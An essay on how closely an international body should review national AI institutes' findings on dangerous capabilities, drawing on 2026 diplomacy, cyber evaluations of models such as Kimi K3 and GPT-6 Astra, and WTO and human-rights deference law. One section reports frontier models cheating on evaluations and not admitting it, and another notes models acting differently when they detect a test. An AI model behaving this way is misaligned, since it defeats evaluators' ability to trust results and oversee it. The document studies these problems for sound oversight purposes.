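# How far an international body should defer to national findings about AI capabilities

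## The question and where it stands

Several governments have set up public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their conclusions matter outside their own countries because a model released in one place is soon in use nearly everywhere. Some governments now want an international body that would act on such conclusions. Each time it received a national report, that body would have to decide whether to accept the report, question it, or replace it with its own conclusion.

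Courts and tribunals that oversee national governments have been deciding for decades how far to defer to them. World Trade Organization panels do this when one country bans another's food on scientific grounds. The European Court of Human Rights does it under the name "margin of appreciation", the room it leaves to national authorities before it finds a violation. No international body has the power to review a national finding about an AI model, so the existing practice comes from other fields, and everything specific to AI is still a proposal.

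National decisions about AI already affect people in other countries without international review. In June 2026, a US government decision took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. No international body had the power to test the government's grounds on behalf of people outside the United States.

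### The terms

Suppose states agree that no developer may release a model that can guide a person with no training in chemistry through making a nerve agent. This agreement sets a capability threshold, which is an agreed level of dangerous ability that triggers a duty when an AI model reaches it. In this case, the duty is not to release the model.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 27 countries (including the US and the UK) and the European Commission agreed that severe risks could come from a model able to "meaningfully assist" non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. That wording identifies an ability but doesn't specify how much help counts as meaningful. Two institutes could therefore agree on a test score but disagree about whether the help was meaningful. Rerunning the test would not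 settle that disagreement, as it might a dispute over the score, so an international body would have to back one institute's judgement or use its own.

A national institute is a government body that tests AI models, such as AISI or CAISI. In the invented case, country A's institute gets the model before release and gives it to volunteers with no background in chemistry, who attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. A second group attempts the same task with only a search engine. If most of the volunteers with the model succeed and hardly any of the others do, the institute might report a finding of crossing, meaning that the model reached the threshold. If both groups do equally badly, it might report a finding of no crossing, meaning that the model did not reach it. A mistaken finding of crossing keeps a safe model from the public, while a mistaken finding of no crossing allows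 a dangerous model to be released.

The report now goes to the international body. The body's standard of review determines how closely it examines someone else's decision. One such standard is "uphold the finding unless no competent tester could have reached it". The most demanding standard is de novo review, which means deciding the question afresh and giving no weight to the earlier decision. The body would obtain the model, run tests with its own staff and announce whatever it found. A much lighter standard is procedural review, in which the body checks how the institute reached its finding, not whether the finding was right. For example, it might check whether the institute tested the version that the developer means to release. If the body finds a fault, it doesn't have to supply the right answer itself. It can remand the finding, which means sending it back to the institute with instructions,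 such as to repeat the trial with more volunteers.

Deference means giving weight to another body's conclusion because that body reached it, in addition to any weight its reasons carry. The international body defers to country A's institute if the institute's report leaves it in some doubt but it accepts the finding anyway, because the institute spent weeks with the model and has a good record. If it checks the report's statistics and finds them convincing, it is relying on the evidence rather than deferring.

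The main argument for deferring is that a national institute may have evidence the international body lacks. It may have tested the model with its safeguards off, seen the developer's confidential documents or drawn on secret intelligence, and it may be unable to put all of that in a report. The main argument against is that the institute answers to a government with its own interests. That government may host the developer, tax it and buy its products, which gives it a reason to be lenient. A government whose own companies compete with the developer has a reason to be harsh. De novo review, in which the international body tests the model itself, would avoid both problems in principle, but it requires access to the model, people who know how to test it and a lot of computing power. No treaty yet obliges anyone to provide these to an international body.

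### The call of September 2026

Governments came closest to asking for such a body on 21 September 2026, when the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, on the Finnish president's website. (Frontier models are the most capable ones at any given time.) The signatories want companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to "trusted evaluation". They also want UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

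That last phrase leaves out who decides that a model has crossed. If a national institute's report were enough to call the meeting, the institution would defer completely at that stage, and states could argue about the evidence at the meeting. If the institution had to satisfy itself first, it would need a standard of review and the staff and time to apply it. "Enable verification" leaves the question open, because an institution could do that by testing models itself or by helping national institutes check each other's work.

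The easier reading is probably that a report of a crossing is enough to trigger a meeting, since a meeting is a small burden compared with a halt. But under that reading, a finding of no crossing would never lead to a meeting, and a state that distrusted another state's clean report would have no way to start the process.

The launch list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission; Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission, and noted that the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict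 controls on AI. On 24 September, in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), he gave the number as 22 countries, which may be the number of names on the launch list. Other leaders can still endorse the call.

The absences matter for any review of national findings because the US and the UK run the two institutes whose findings an international body would most want to read. The companies most likely to build a model that crosses a threshold are also American, with Chinese companies some way behind. So the governments asking for an institution are mostly not the ones whose work it would review. An institution with only the present signatories as members would depend on outsiders for its most important evidence, and would have no leverage over them if that evidence came late or incomplete.

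A smaller group returned to the subject on 9 November 2026, at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris. Six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

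The Paris signatories rely on national authorities. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), as released by the Prime Minister of Canada, they promise compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent third-party evaluation. The promise puts nobody above the national authority. The signatories also promise to publish the non-sensitive findings of evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and results. This second promise is more useful to a future reviewer, who could at least compare one institute's report with another's.

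The French version of the declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification as areas that urgently need results. The Canadian version differs by one word, omitting verification. This may be a drafting error, and it would be unwise to infer much from it. A larger gap is that the signatories set no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc points out. Until states agree on a limit and attach a duty to it, there is no capability threshold in the strict sense, so a national institute cannot find that a model has crossed one.

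The institutes do cooperate with one another. The Paris signatories see a role for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in making evaluation methods and results easier to compare. In 2024, the UK government announced that leaders at the Seoul summit had agreed to have a network of institutes share information about models' capabilities and risks. Sharing falls well short of review, because an institute that receives another's results can learn from them or ignore them, and neither choice affects the duty of a developer in another country.

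### Washington, London and the United Nations

The US government opposes creating any new institution. On 1 September 2026, before a meeting of ministers from the G20 group of large economies in North Carolina, a White House official said that members should not establish new bodies to oversee AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report, describes the argument as procedural, because Washington was not proposing its own preferred rules but pressing others not to create bodies that could write rules. According to Aguirre, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI at the UN General Assembly three weeks later.

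The G20 innovation ministers' meeting in North Carolina ended on 2 September with a consensus statement. *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) lists the statement's six pillars: pro-innovation policy, technology for prosperity, workforce development, intellectual property, standards, and investment in supply chains. Only the pillar on standards comes close to covering testing. As Stan notes, the G20 cannot compel anyone, but governments cite its agreed language when they act at home, so a sentence against new oversight bodies could influence national policy after the meeting. Members would find it hard to agree on such a sentence, because leaders or ministers from five of them (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye) signed the September call.

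The American position contains no theory of deference, but in practice, with no reviewer in place, a CAISI finding stands unless CAISI or the US government changes it. Other governments cannot send the finding back for reconsideration, though they can disbelieve it and can keep a model out of their own markets if they have laws that allow it.

The British government wants an international agreement on AI, with its own institute, AISI, near the centre of it. In September Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that the UK would use its 2027 G20 presidency to broker a worldwide deal. *Andy Burnham wants the UK to use its G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he cited AISI's expertise as one reason Britain could act as an "honest broker". On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact and set out four guardrails: human intervention when AI goes wrong, disclosure of risks and reporting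 of incidents, independent safety checks, and safeguards against misuse. *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the compact is still a proposal, which Burnham is asking other governments to support. AISI is due to publish standards for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami.

"Independent" in the British plan seems to mean independent of the developer, but not necessarily of a government, since Burnham suggested that AISI could help to assess companies' models. The UK would be brokering the rules while running one of the main institutes that work under them, so other states may reasonably ask who checks AISI. AISI's skill is a reason to give its findings weight, but it does not settle how much weight a sceptical government should give them, or what should happen when CAISI assesses the same model and disagrees.

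The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has gone furthest in calling for outside oversight. On 23 November 2026, at the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, he urged member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year and to establish independent, credible oversight. Xinhua, in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), also reports his view that countries need credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems. Participants at the summit proposed shared regional pools of processors to give more countries basic computing power.

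Most countries have no institute able to test a frontier model, so in practice they have to decide whose findings to rely on. An international body that only passed on American or British findings would add little to what these countries can already read.

The G20 leaders will meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026 (Global Governance Media, *G20 USA The Miami Summit*, 2026). As of early December, it is not known whether they will adopt, soften or drop the American request.

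### What the published proposals provide

Researchers have proposed designs for international AI oversight that are more detailed than anything governments have signed. These designs mostly specify who sets the standards, who tests and who can impose a penalty. They give much less detail on how far one body should accept another's findings.

Robert Trager and colleagues, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or individual AI projects. A state would earn certification by regulating AI to an international standard. Other states would enforce the standard by refusing imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions. Trager and colleagues draw on existing bodies that work in roughly this way,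 including the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering.

This moves the review to an earlier stage. The organization would closely examine a country's oversight system and then, presumably, accept its findings. Trager and colleagues give no rule for reviewing a single finding about a single model, and that gap would soon cause problems. Suppose a certified country's institute reports that a model has not crossed a capability threshold, and a week later testers elsewhere show that it has. The organization could threaten the country's certification, but that is a slow and very severe response to what may be one honest mistake, and it would have no milder way to challenge the finding itself. Certification is much more useful against careless or captured regulators than when a good regulator gets a hard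 case wrong.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, recommends a conditional AI safety treaty. Developing a model with more than a set amount of computing power would require rigorous oversight. An international network of AI safety institutes would then oversee audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. The network would have authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

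Here the national institutes together form the international body, so the question becomes how far equals should defer to one another, and the treaty proposal has no rule for this. If the institute of the developer's home country audits a model and is satisfied, the other institutes might accept its finding, vote on it, or insist on testing the model again. Accepting the finding would let the developer's own government decide whether to pause. If any member could demand a new test, the home institute's audit would be provisional, and a hostile member could delay a competitor's model for as long as the tests took.

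*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, November 2026) argues that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. If this is right, it weakens one argument for deference, that outsiders have no means of checking. A rule would still be needed, because an auditor who arrives after a national institute has reported has to decide whether to start from the institute's result or from nothing.

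A proposal from 2022 uses the language of deference and would allow national AI bodies a margin of appreciation. That term leaves open how much deference they would receive. At the European Court of Human Rights, the margin is wide in some cases and narrow in others, and most of the legal work goes into the factors that set its width. Those factors developed in disputes over matters such as public morals, national security and private life. Someone would have to work out which of them apply to a dispute about what a model can do.

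## What a national capability finding claims and how it can be wrong

When a national institute reports whether a model crossed a capability threshold, it makes four claims. In the invented nerve-agent case, the institute first measures performance, finding, say, that 14 of 20 volunteers complete the stand-in task with the model, against 2 of 20 with a search engine. From that it infers that the model would help untrained people with the real agent about as much as it helped with the harmless substitute. It then interprets the threshold's wording, deciding that this much help is what the states meant by "guide". It also judges how much risk is tolerable, for instance in deciding how sure it must be before clearing a model.

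A reviewer can check the measurement by going through the logs or running the trial again. Checking the inference from a stand-in task to the real one takes chemists, who can tell whether the stand-in leaves out the hardest step. No experiment will settle the reading of a phrase like "meaningfully assist". How much danger a population should accept is a political judgment, and people who are good at testing models have no special authority on it. Real reports rarely separate these layers, so a reviewer has to do it.

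### The Kimi K3 assessment in four layers

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by 27 July. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model and alter it. AISI and CAISI tested the model's hacking ability together, and CAISI (2026) published their preliminary assessment on 23 July. The assessment is a good example of what an international body would receive, although it contains no finding on whether Kimi K3 crossed a threshold, since states had agreed none. Its headline result is that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models".

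One of the two tests the institutes ran was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It measures how far a model gets towards a working attack using each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had until then been the best at hacking among models with public weights. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

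The other test, The Last Ones, is a cyber range, which is a simulated network that a model tries to break into. It has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 finished the whole chain in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models finished it in six and seven of ten.

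CAISI drew 95% confidence intervals around the benchmark scores and warned that the interval for Kimi K3's overall ability was wider than for other models, because the estimate came from ExploitBench alone. For the range result, one success in ten runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate from 0.3% to 44.5%. The runs therefore show that Kimi K3 can finish the range, but they give little idea how often it would.

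**Inference.** From the one complete run, the institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They also noted that, unlike real networks, the range has no active defenders or defensive tools, doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route to the goal planted by its designers. This inference stays close to the evidence. Inferring an overall score for cyber capability from 41 flaws in one piece of browser software goes much further beyond the evidence. The error bars do not fully cover the added uncertainty, because they reflect chance variation within a test, and a model could be poor at attacking browsers but good at some other kind of intrusion.

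Whether test results show that a model has crossed a threshold can depend on how the threshold is worded. There is no agreed threshold, but OpenAI's internal rules provide an example. Under those rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. Nothing in the Kimi K3 results comes near this. But if the threshold were "can complete an attack on a company network without human help", one success in ten might be enough to find that the model had crossed it, based on the same measurements.

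"Hardened" is a difficult word even for specialists. Irregular, an outside evaluator, judged in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that this OpenAI model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI later watched the same model break into a simulated network that had been through a security design review. Both evaluators may be right about what they saw. If a threshold used the word "hardened", an international body would have to decide which kind of target the states meant.

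**Tolerable risk.** One success in ten may be a lot if an attacker can afford repeated attempts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a full-length range run with GLM-5.2 at about $46. If Kimi K3 costs about the same, ten attempts would cost less than $500, and with a true success rate of 10%, the chance that at least one works is 65%. Failed attempts on a real network might alert its owner, so 65% is probably too high for a well-guarded company, though it may be about right for a small firm that doesn't monitor its network. AISI also points out that once a developer has published the weights, nobody can withdraw them or reliably enforce safeguards on them.

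The two institutes gave no opinion on whether Moonshot should go ahead, but their choice of headline still matters. "Significantly below the frontier" and "can attack a small company network by itself" are both accurate, but only the first is reassuring. A reviewer should be careful not to mistake a summary's tone for a conclusion about risk.

### Why failures prove less than successes

One sound success shows that a model has an ability. A failure can mean that the model can't do the task, but it can also mean that the testers didn't bring the ability out. Testers try to bring it out, which is called elicitation, by giving the model better instructions, more time to reason, added tools or further training. A finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold can therefore be sound even if elicitation was mediocre, while a finding that it hasn't depends almost entirely on how good the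 elicitation was.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) is the institutes' own network, which the Paris signatories mention. Its guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), describes several ways a capable model can score badly. The instructions may suit a different model, or the safeguards may make it refuse. The company hosting it may be running a degraded version. Some models also behave differently when something in the task suggests a test, and their outputs don't always show that they have detected it.

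AISI met this problem with GLM-5.2, which kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI said it could not tell from the record of steps whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan. The difference matters a good deal because better software around the model might fix the second problem with fairly little work. AISI also said it had probably slightly underestimated the models with public weights, since it had made no special effort to elicit their capabilities. Outsiders can make that effort for as long as they like after release.

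Even with perfect elicitation, a short run of failures leaves a lot of room. Suppose a model succeeds with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The probability that it fails all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher success rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

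| Runs, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

An institute that reports "no successes in ten attempts" has not ruled out that the model succeeds one time in four. If all thirty of thirty attempts fail, the upper bound drops to just under one in ten. For Kimi K3's 0 out of 41 on the most severe outcome, the same formula gives a bound of about 7%. That bound applies to the average success rate over tasks of that kind and assumes the tasks are independent. How low the bound should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do and how likely it seemed beforehand that the model would cross the threshold.

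Testers can afford more runs. AISI's figure for a full-length run with Claude Opus 4.5 was about $85, so 299 runs would cost about $25,000. But the formula bounds the success rate only in the setup that the testers used. If every run has the same bad prompt or lacks the same tool, repeated failures will lower the bound without showing what the model could do with a better setup.

The effect is easy to put in numbers. Let q be the probability that the setup has a flaw that blocks success whatever the model's ability. A capable model then fails all n runs with probability

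q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^n

If q, the probability that a flawed setup makes the model fail every run, is 10%, and the model would succeed half the time in a sound setup, the probability of seeing only failures is 10.1% after ten runs and 10.0% after a thousand. More runs make it very unlikely that a sound setup would produce only failures, but they don't reduce q. Only a change to the setup can do that, such as new prompts, different tools, or a separate team that tests the model independently.

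AISI has described such a flaw in one of its own cyber evaluations, which it accidentally misconfigured so that no model could have solved it. A thousand runs would all have failed, giving an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate. AISI found the fault, but a reviewer who saw only the final score could not have found it.

A reviewer of a finding that a model did not cross a threshold should therefore spend less time on the number of runs than on the record of what the testers tried. A report that names one prompt and no alternatives is weak evidence, however many runs it includes. NAAIMES asks evaluators to write down each setting they changed, why they changed it and what happened, including the settings they dropped. Its guidance also covers the opposite error, in which testers tune their prompts on the same questions they report on and make the model look better than it is. To avoid this,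 it suggests tuning on 70 to 80% of the questions and keeping the rest unseen for the final score.

### When a success is not what it seems

A success has this advantage only if the model really did the task. In July 2026 AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, on models that break the rules of a test to reach its goal. All five models it covered attempted to cheat in some runs. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model.

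These rates count attempts, whether or not they succeeded. They are also minimum figures, because AISI used an automated monitor that may have missed some cases. Asking the models helped little, because they did not reliably admit what they had done, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. For its published capability results, AISI has staff read the transcripts, and it knows of no case in which undetected cheating raised a score. AISI acknowledges that it cannot rule out cheating that nobody noticed.

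A finding that a model has a capability can be wrong because the model cheated on the test, but it is still easier to check than a finding that the model lacks one. A reviewer can follow the attack step by step in the transcript of a successful run and see whether the model cheated. The transcript of a failed run can't rule out that a better prompt would have worked.

A genuine success also proves a capability only under the conditions in which it happened. The clearest recent case is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December 2026, which covers AISI's hardest cyber range. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network that had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in, which removes one of the main reservations about The Last Ones. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in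 on all 12 attempts. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, so chance is not a serious worry with this result. Applying the formula for failures in reverse puts the true success rate at 77.9% or more, with 95% confidence. The test conditions do limit what the result shows. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

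Each condition matters to a different threshold. Switching off the safeguards suits a threshold for what a model is able to do, because users may get round safeguards and anyone who steals the model may remove them. A threshold for what customers can do with the public product needs a test with the safeguards on, and AISI says its results do not reflect performance in that case. Because the test had no defenders, it does not show whether the model could get through a network where people respond to alarms. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, which might give a team watching for alarms time to act, though many companies have no such team at night.

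The head start is harder to assess. Because of it, the runs do not show the model getting in from the intended starting point. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access and still failed, the access alone was not enough to solve the range, and the Astra models' success still reflects a real difference in skill. A reviewer would want to know what the error gave the models and whether the successful runs used it. A remand limited to a few more runs with the error fixed would suit this case.

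### What the institutes have agreed about comparing results

An international body will often have two reports on the same model, and it needs to know whether a difference between them comes from the model or from the testing. NAAIMES exists partly to help it tell which. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

The network's guidance separates scoring from elicitation, the way testers get answers out of the model. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and the same graders. Prompts and settings may differ between models when the aim is to find each model's best performance, since a prompt that suits one model can make another perform worse. This is sensible, but two institutes can follow the guidance and still report different results because one was better at elicitation. The higher score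 is then usually the better guide to what the model can do, provided that the model did not cheat and the testers did not tune their elicitation on the final questions.

NAAIMES also asks evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, the hosting company, the version of the test code and all the settings. With these records, a reviewer could check most of the measurement layer without using the model.

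The guidance covers automated question-and-answer tests, for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. It does not cover how to interpret results, human uplift studies such as the nerve-agent trial, or agentic evaluations, in which a model acts over many steps with tools, as in both cyber ranges. The network says that much of its advice still applies to the agentic ones. Agentic evaluations and uplift studies are the tests most likely to decide a dispute about a dangerous threshold, but their methods are the least agreed. The network plans to address agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

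AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists how much the members should share with each other as an open question, though they agree that evaluations should be repeatable in principle and that reports should state their uncertainty. Publishing the method of a weapons-related test could help someone build the weapon. It could also spoil the test if the questions end up in the training data of later models. The Canadian institute proposes selective disclosure in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. Evaluators would report enough for others to understand and trust a result, but withhold sensitive datasets and techniques that defeat safeguards. An international body would then receive a clear account of the method without the material it needs to repeat the test.

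Agreement among the network's institutes reflects what their governments could accept as well as what the science supports, so the network should not be treated as neutral. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. Governments do this in most standards bodies, and the technical advice can still be good.

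### Access to the model

All of this assumes that an institute gets to test the model. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI had usually tested such models before their public release. This time, the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to Politico reporting recounted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

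Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, says more specifically that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. That concern is reasonable for a model that can find unknown flaws in software, but the request also left AISI, an institute in a close US ally, unable to say anything about those models before release.

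The policy did not last long in that form. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request, allowing American developers to give AISI early access again. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Reuters version carried by the Straits Times, notes that the White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. By 1 December AISI was publishing results on two OpenAI models with their safeguards off, which it could hardly have obtained without the company's help.

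The episode shows that the number of national findings on a model can depend on one government's permission. If only CAISI has tested a model, the lack of a conflicting report from AISI is not evidence that AISI agrees. Testers also get different levels of access. In its work on cheating, AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left them out of that part of the analysis. The institutes could run only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. A finding should state which version the testers had, for how long, and what they could not see or switch off.

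Public weights remove most of this problem for testers, though they may bring other dangers. AISI planned to run its usual tests on Kimi K3 once Moonshot had published the weights, and it would not need anyone's permission to do so.

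## Choosing how closely to review

The international body has to decide how much of the institute's work to check. It could accept the report because of who signed it, or set the report aside and redo all the work. Several levels of review lie between these, and each lets different errors through. To compare them, suppose that country A's institute reports no crossing in the nerve-agent trial.

### From acceptance to de novo review

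With acceptance, the body needs only the report and proof that the institute issued it, and it can act the same day. But it catches no errors, not even a misreading of the threshold that an outsider would quickly spot.

A slightly stricter body would reject a finding only for bad faith or manifest error. *A Margin of Appreciation* (Born, Morris and Forrest, 2020) recounts a 1925 case in which the arbitrator Max Huber had to decide whether Spain was liable for injuries its military operations in Morocco had caused to British nationals. He held that an international court could step in only for "manifest abuse" of the authorities' room for judgement. Huber then went through each British claim anyway and demanded "higher vigilance" from Spain, so the level of review a tribunal announces may not be the one it applies. To review an AI finding this way, the body would need the report, someone who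 knows the subject well enough to recognise an absurd result, and some idea of who in government handled the report before publication. It might catch an institute that tested the wrong model, but it would miss honest mistakes that take work to find, and weak elicitation is nearly always one of those.

Procedural review requires the logs, the settings, the test protocol and a record of any conflicts of interest. The closest written model is the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods that exporters sell at unfairly low prices. Under its terms, as described in *Determining the Appropriate Standard of Review in WTO Disputes* (Guzman, 2009), a panel asks whether the national authorities established the facts properly and evaluated them without bias. If they did, the panel must not overturn their evaluation, even if it would have reached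 a different one. Procedural review would not catch a well-run test that measures the wrong thing. For example, Country A's institute could follow its protocol perfectly with a stand-in task that leaves out the hardest step.

To judge whether the institute's reasons are coherent and supported, the body needs the underlying data, a good share of the transcripts, and specialists who can follow the argument. Chemists would probably notice the missing step. But the reviewer sees only what the institute did. If nobody tried the prompt that would have worked, the reasons may be coherent even though the conclusion is wrong. The food-safety test that WTO panels use, which the next section covers, applies roughly this level of review.

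Independent retesting requires the version of the model that the institute tested, along with testers and computing power. AISI's runs on a cyber range cost little, so money may be the smaller obstacle. Retesting catches false or careless measurements, and it also catches poor elicitation if the second team works differently. It can't show whether the institute interpreted the threshold correctly.

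De novo review requires all of this plus the developer's confidential documents, any secret intelligence, and the authority to interpret the threshold and decide how much doubt to tolerate. It prevents the institute's errors from affecting the result, but leaves nobody to catch the reviewer's own. Strict de novo review would also waste evidence, because the body would have to disregard a success that the institute recorded but the body's own testers couldn't repeat, even though one sound success is stronger evidence than many failures.

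In a dispute over hormone-treated beef, the WTO's Appellate Body described the standard of review as "neither de novo review as such, nor 'total deference'". As Guzman points out, that leaves nearly everything between those two extremes open.

The body can review some parts of a report more closely than others. Guzman would have WTO panels review questions of law almost from scratch and largely defer on science and risk. The first half of that advice seems right for AI findings. The anti-dumping agreement instead makes panels accept any permissible reading that a national authority adopts. If capability thresholds worked that way, a model with the same scores could be over the threshold in one country and under it in another. The second half of the advice is less convincing, because the usual reasons for deferring on science apply less well to AI.

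### The case for deferring and the case against

Guzman's main reason is that a state knows its own economy better than a panel does, and has more time and money to study it. A panel is also badly placed to judge local preferences and politics. At the European Court of Human Rights, this is known as the "better placed" argument. Gerards (2011) explains in *Pluralism, Deference and the Margin of Appreciation Doctrine* that a supranational court often doesn't know enough about the national circumstances or debates behind a measure to judge whether it was necessary.

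Much of the "better placed" argument is about local knowledge, but what a model can do doesn't depend on where it is used. A model that can break into a network in London can do it in Nairobi. The national institute's real advantages are its skilled staff and its access to the model, and a government or a developer could give both to an international body. Until one does, the national institute remains better placed to assess capabilities. The argument still applies in full to judgments about how much risk a population will accept.

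Another reason to defer is that a government that halts a model must answer to its own voters and courts for the lost income and uses, while the staff of an international body answer to no electorate. Guzman objects to de novo review partly for this reason, since it would let panels decide how much risk a country's citizens must face before their government may regulate.

States have also agreed to give international bodies only limited powers. In the hormones case, the Appellate Body held that the standard of review must reflect the balance between the powers that members gave the WTO and those they kept. Gerards, writing about the courts of the European Union, treats deference as a practical way to avoid open conflict with national courts that might refuse to follow EU rulings. An international AI body would have at least as much reason for caution, since it could hardly force the US government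 to comply.

But a government may have a stake in the developer or its rivals, which is a reason to defer less. Guzman accepts that domestic pressure may lead a government to misrepresent its conclusions, and he considers neutrality a panel's main strength.

Harm abroad weakens the accountability argument. If country A's institute wrongly clears a model, some of the victims may live in countries B and C and have no vote in country A. Country A's government would be accountable to the people who gain most from the release but only to some of those who could be hurt.

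Deference can also treat states unequally. Suppose the body trusts AISI because of its record and doubts a new institute in a smaller country because it has none. The new institute may never build a record, since few developers will give it a model to test. The body could reduce this problem by basing deference on things any institute can show, such as complete logs and a full account of its elicitation. It would also have to check the trusted institutes from time to time, or it couldn't tell if one had become worse.

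### Shany's general margin of appreciation

In international law, deference varies from one treaty and court to another. In *Toward a General Margin of Appreciation Doctrine in International Law?*, Shany (2005) argued that the reasons for the Strasbourg margin of appreciation, and for similar doctrines in the domestic law of many states, also support a margin in general international law, at least for some kinds of rules. He also argued that the International Court of Justice (ICJ) should reconsider its position. If he is right, an international AI body would have reason to defer even if its treaty didn't mention deference.

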